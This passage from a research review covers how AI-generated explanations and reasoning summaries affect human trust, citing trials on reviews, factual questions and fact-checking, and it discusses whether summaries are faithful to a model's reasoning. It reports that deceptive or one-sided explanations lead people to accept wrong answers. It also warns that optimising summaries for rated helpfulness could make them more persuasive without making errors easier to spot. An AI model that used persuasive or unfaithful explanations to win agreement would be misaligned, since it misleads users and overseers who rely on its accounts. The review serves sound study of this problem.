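The study is more informative about what people felt they had learned. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of R1's full traces. The one-sided arguments came from a model that hadn't solved the problem.

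People accepted 77.3% of the answers when they found the summary helpful and 25.0% when they didn't, but they judged the answers with nearly the same accuracy in both cases (57.0% and 58.3%). They rated the summary after judging the answer, so doubts about the answer may have lowered the rating. Even so, a company that used helpfulness ratings to improve its summaries could easily end up with more persuasive summaries that are no better at exposing mistakes.

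### Explanations that raise agreement

Larger studies give better evidence that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so each could correct the other's mistakes. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases that supported the predicted label for the reviews, and written arguments of one or two sentences for the law school questions.

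On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84%. People who saw the AI's prediction with a confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the predicted label reached 88%. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The same happened with the law school questions.

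Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about these, explaining its prediction made people 5% more accurate than showing its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors on book reviews were easy to spot, and that participants then learned to rely on it less.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with answers from ChatGPT. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The last column below applies the formula for false trust to the agreement rates.

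| What people saw | Agreed with right answers (%) | Agreed with wrong answers (%) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2 | 78.2 | 53.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 51.4 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 48.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 49.0 |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but false trust fell slightly, as in the worked example. Anyone who looked only at false trust would not see that people had accepted more errors.

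Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of links from a chatbot. However, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. One self-contradictory explanation, for a wrong answer about Brazil, put the country's population at 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, so Brazil had only about half of the continent's people. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues hadn't introduced the contradictions deliberately, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

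If the effect is real, it is a problem for summaries, because a summarizer that tidies up a contradiction or leaves out an abandoned attempt removes a warning that readers could have used. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) adds some support from a study of moral judgements. Participants received reasoning that was sound, incomplete, contradictory or partly invented, and omissions and a confident tone were the strongest predictors of misplaced trust.

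### When persuasion pays

The cost of a persuasive explanation depends on how often the system is wrong. If the acceptance rates in the science study stayed the same but only 5% of the answers were wrong, people would judge correctly 72% of the time with the one-sided argument and 67% with arguments for and against. The more persuasive text would now come out ahead, because nearly all the answers it led people to accept would be right. (Someone who accepted everything would be right 95% of the time.)

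People would probably trust a more reliable system more, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show that an experiment in which half the answers are wrong cannot determine which explanation is best for a system that rarely errs. Such an experiment can show how readers behave when errors occur, which may matter more if a single error has serious consequences.

### Trials with fact-checking explanations

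Generated explanations can help people check claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people claims that others had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims, another saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those passages.

| Accuracy (%) | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
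|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59 | 73 | 74 |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61 | 79 | 87 |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49 | 54 | 35 |

Readers of the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for readers of the passages. They were as accurate overall as the passage readers but did much worse when ChatGPT was wrong. They were slightly less accurate than ChatGPT, which was right about 78% of the claims. Si and colleagues showed a fourth group arguments for both sides, which reduced reliance on wrong explanations but made people no more accurate than the passages did.

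Later trials also found that people follow bad advice. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reported that people's accuracy in judging headlines fell by 14 percentage points after they read deceptive generated explanations. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1. The chatbots changed people's trust in the headlines even when the chatbots' verdicts were wrong or inconclusive.

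These results don't show how much the explanation contributed, because readers received a verdict along with it. Perhaps the verdict "false" alone would have persuaded them almost as well. The chatbots in the 2026 trial always gave a verdict first and then reasons, so that trial can't separate their effects.

In *Show me the evidence*, all 208 participants saw the system's verdict and its certainty score. One group also saw an explanation that cited or summarized the evidence for the verdict, much like the justifications that fact-checking summarizers produce. Another group saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the prediction or do more research.

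| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a right prediction (%) | 72.8 | 76.1 | 71.4 |
| Used a wrong prediction (%) | 35.5 | 39.5 | 32.1 |
| Opened all the evidence (%) | 83 | 57 | 55 |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the predictions, but people who saw an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. They may have read the explanation instead of the evidence, which saves time when the explanation is accurate. The researchers think having the evidence one click away may have protected people from following wrong predictions. Explanations could do more harm where the evidence is harder to reach.

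Giving readers two explanations doesn't reliably help. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, combined one explanation of a claim's wording with another of its social context, such as who had shared it. People detected misinformation better with both explanations than with either one alone when the two agreed, but did no better than with no explanation when they conflicted. Some participants examined the reasons more critically when the explanations conflicted, but others relied on what they already believed.

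### Why reader trials cannot settle faithfulness

None of these trials was designed to compare explanations known to be faithful with ones known to be unfaithful, and several used texts unconnected to the model's choice. Kim and colleagues generated their explanations by giving ChatGPT a right or wrong answer and asking why it was correct. For the law school questions, a researcher on Bansal's team wrote the arguments with help from a test-preparation book, while a separate neural network made the predictions.

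The clearest example is the science study, where people were equally accurate with R1's own trace and with arguments for and against its answer. Those arguments came from a model that had been shown only R1's answer. In the sample problem, they listed mistakes somebody could make, such as getting a sign wrong, rather than actual errors.

A summary can help readers judge a classifier's answer even if it doesn't reflect how the classifier reached that answer. Suppose a classifier that reacts to mentions of boats gives a negative label to a glowing review of a sailing film. A separate summarizer writes, "The reviewer loved the film but found the sound a little too loud." This summary is unfaithful as an explanation because it doesn't reflect why the classifier chose the label, but readers can see from it that the label is wrong.

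A faithful explanation can instead lead readers to reject a correct label. The classifier correctly labelled the original boat review as negative, but the label depended on the word "boat". A reader who learns this may well reject the label, and a trial would count that as a mistake. Yet the reader will now know to check the label on the next review of a sailing film.

Trials that score each judgement separately can miss this benefit, which is more likely to appear when people use a system repeatedly and learn how well it performed. Bansal's participants labelled 50 reviews and learned after each one whether they had been right, while participants in the science study judged only eight answers.

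Researchers can't determine whether an explanation is faithful just by asking readers. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of 16 people thought ChatGPT's responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. They thought so especially when the responses had sources or were set out in steps, though neither feature shows that the account is true.

A trial could measure both properties if the researchers already knew what had caused the model's answers. They could reuse the hint test, with some right hints and some wrong ones, and keep only the cases where the model switched its answer. One group of readers would see a summary that mentions the hint, and another would see an equally long summary that gives only subject-matter reasons. The researchers would record how many right and wrong answers each group accepted, then ask both groups to predict the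 model's answer to a new question with a hint. Readers who knew about the hints might predict the model's answers much better without being any better at telling which were right.
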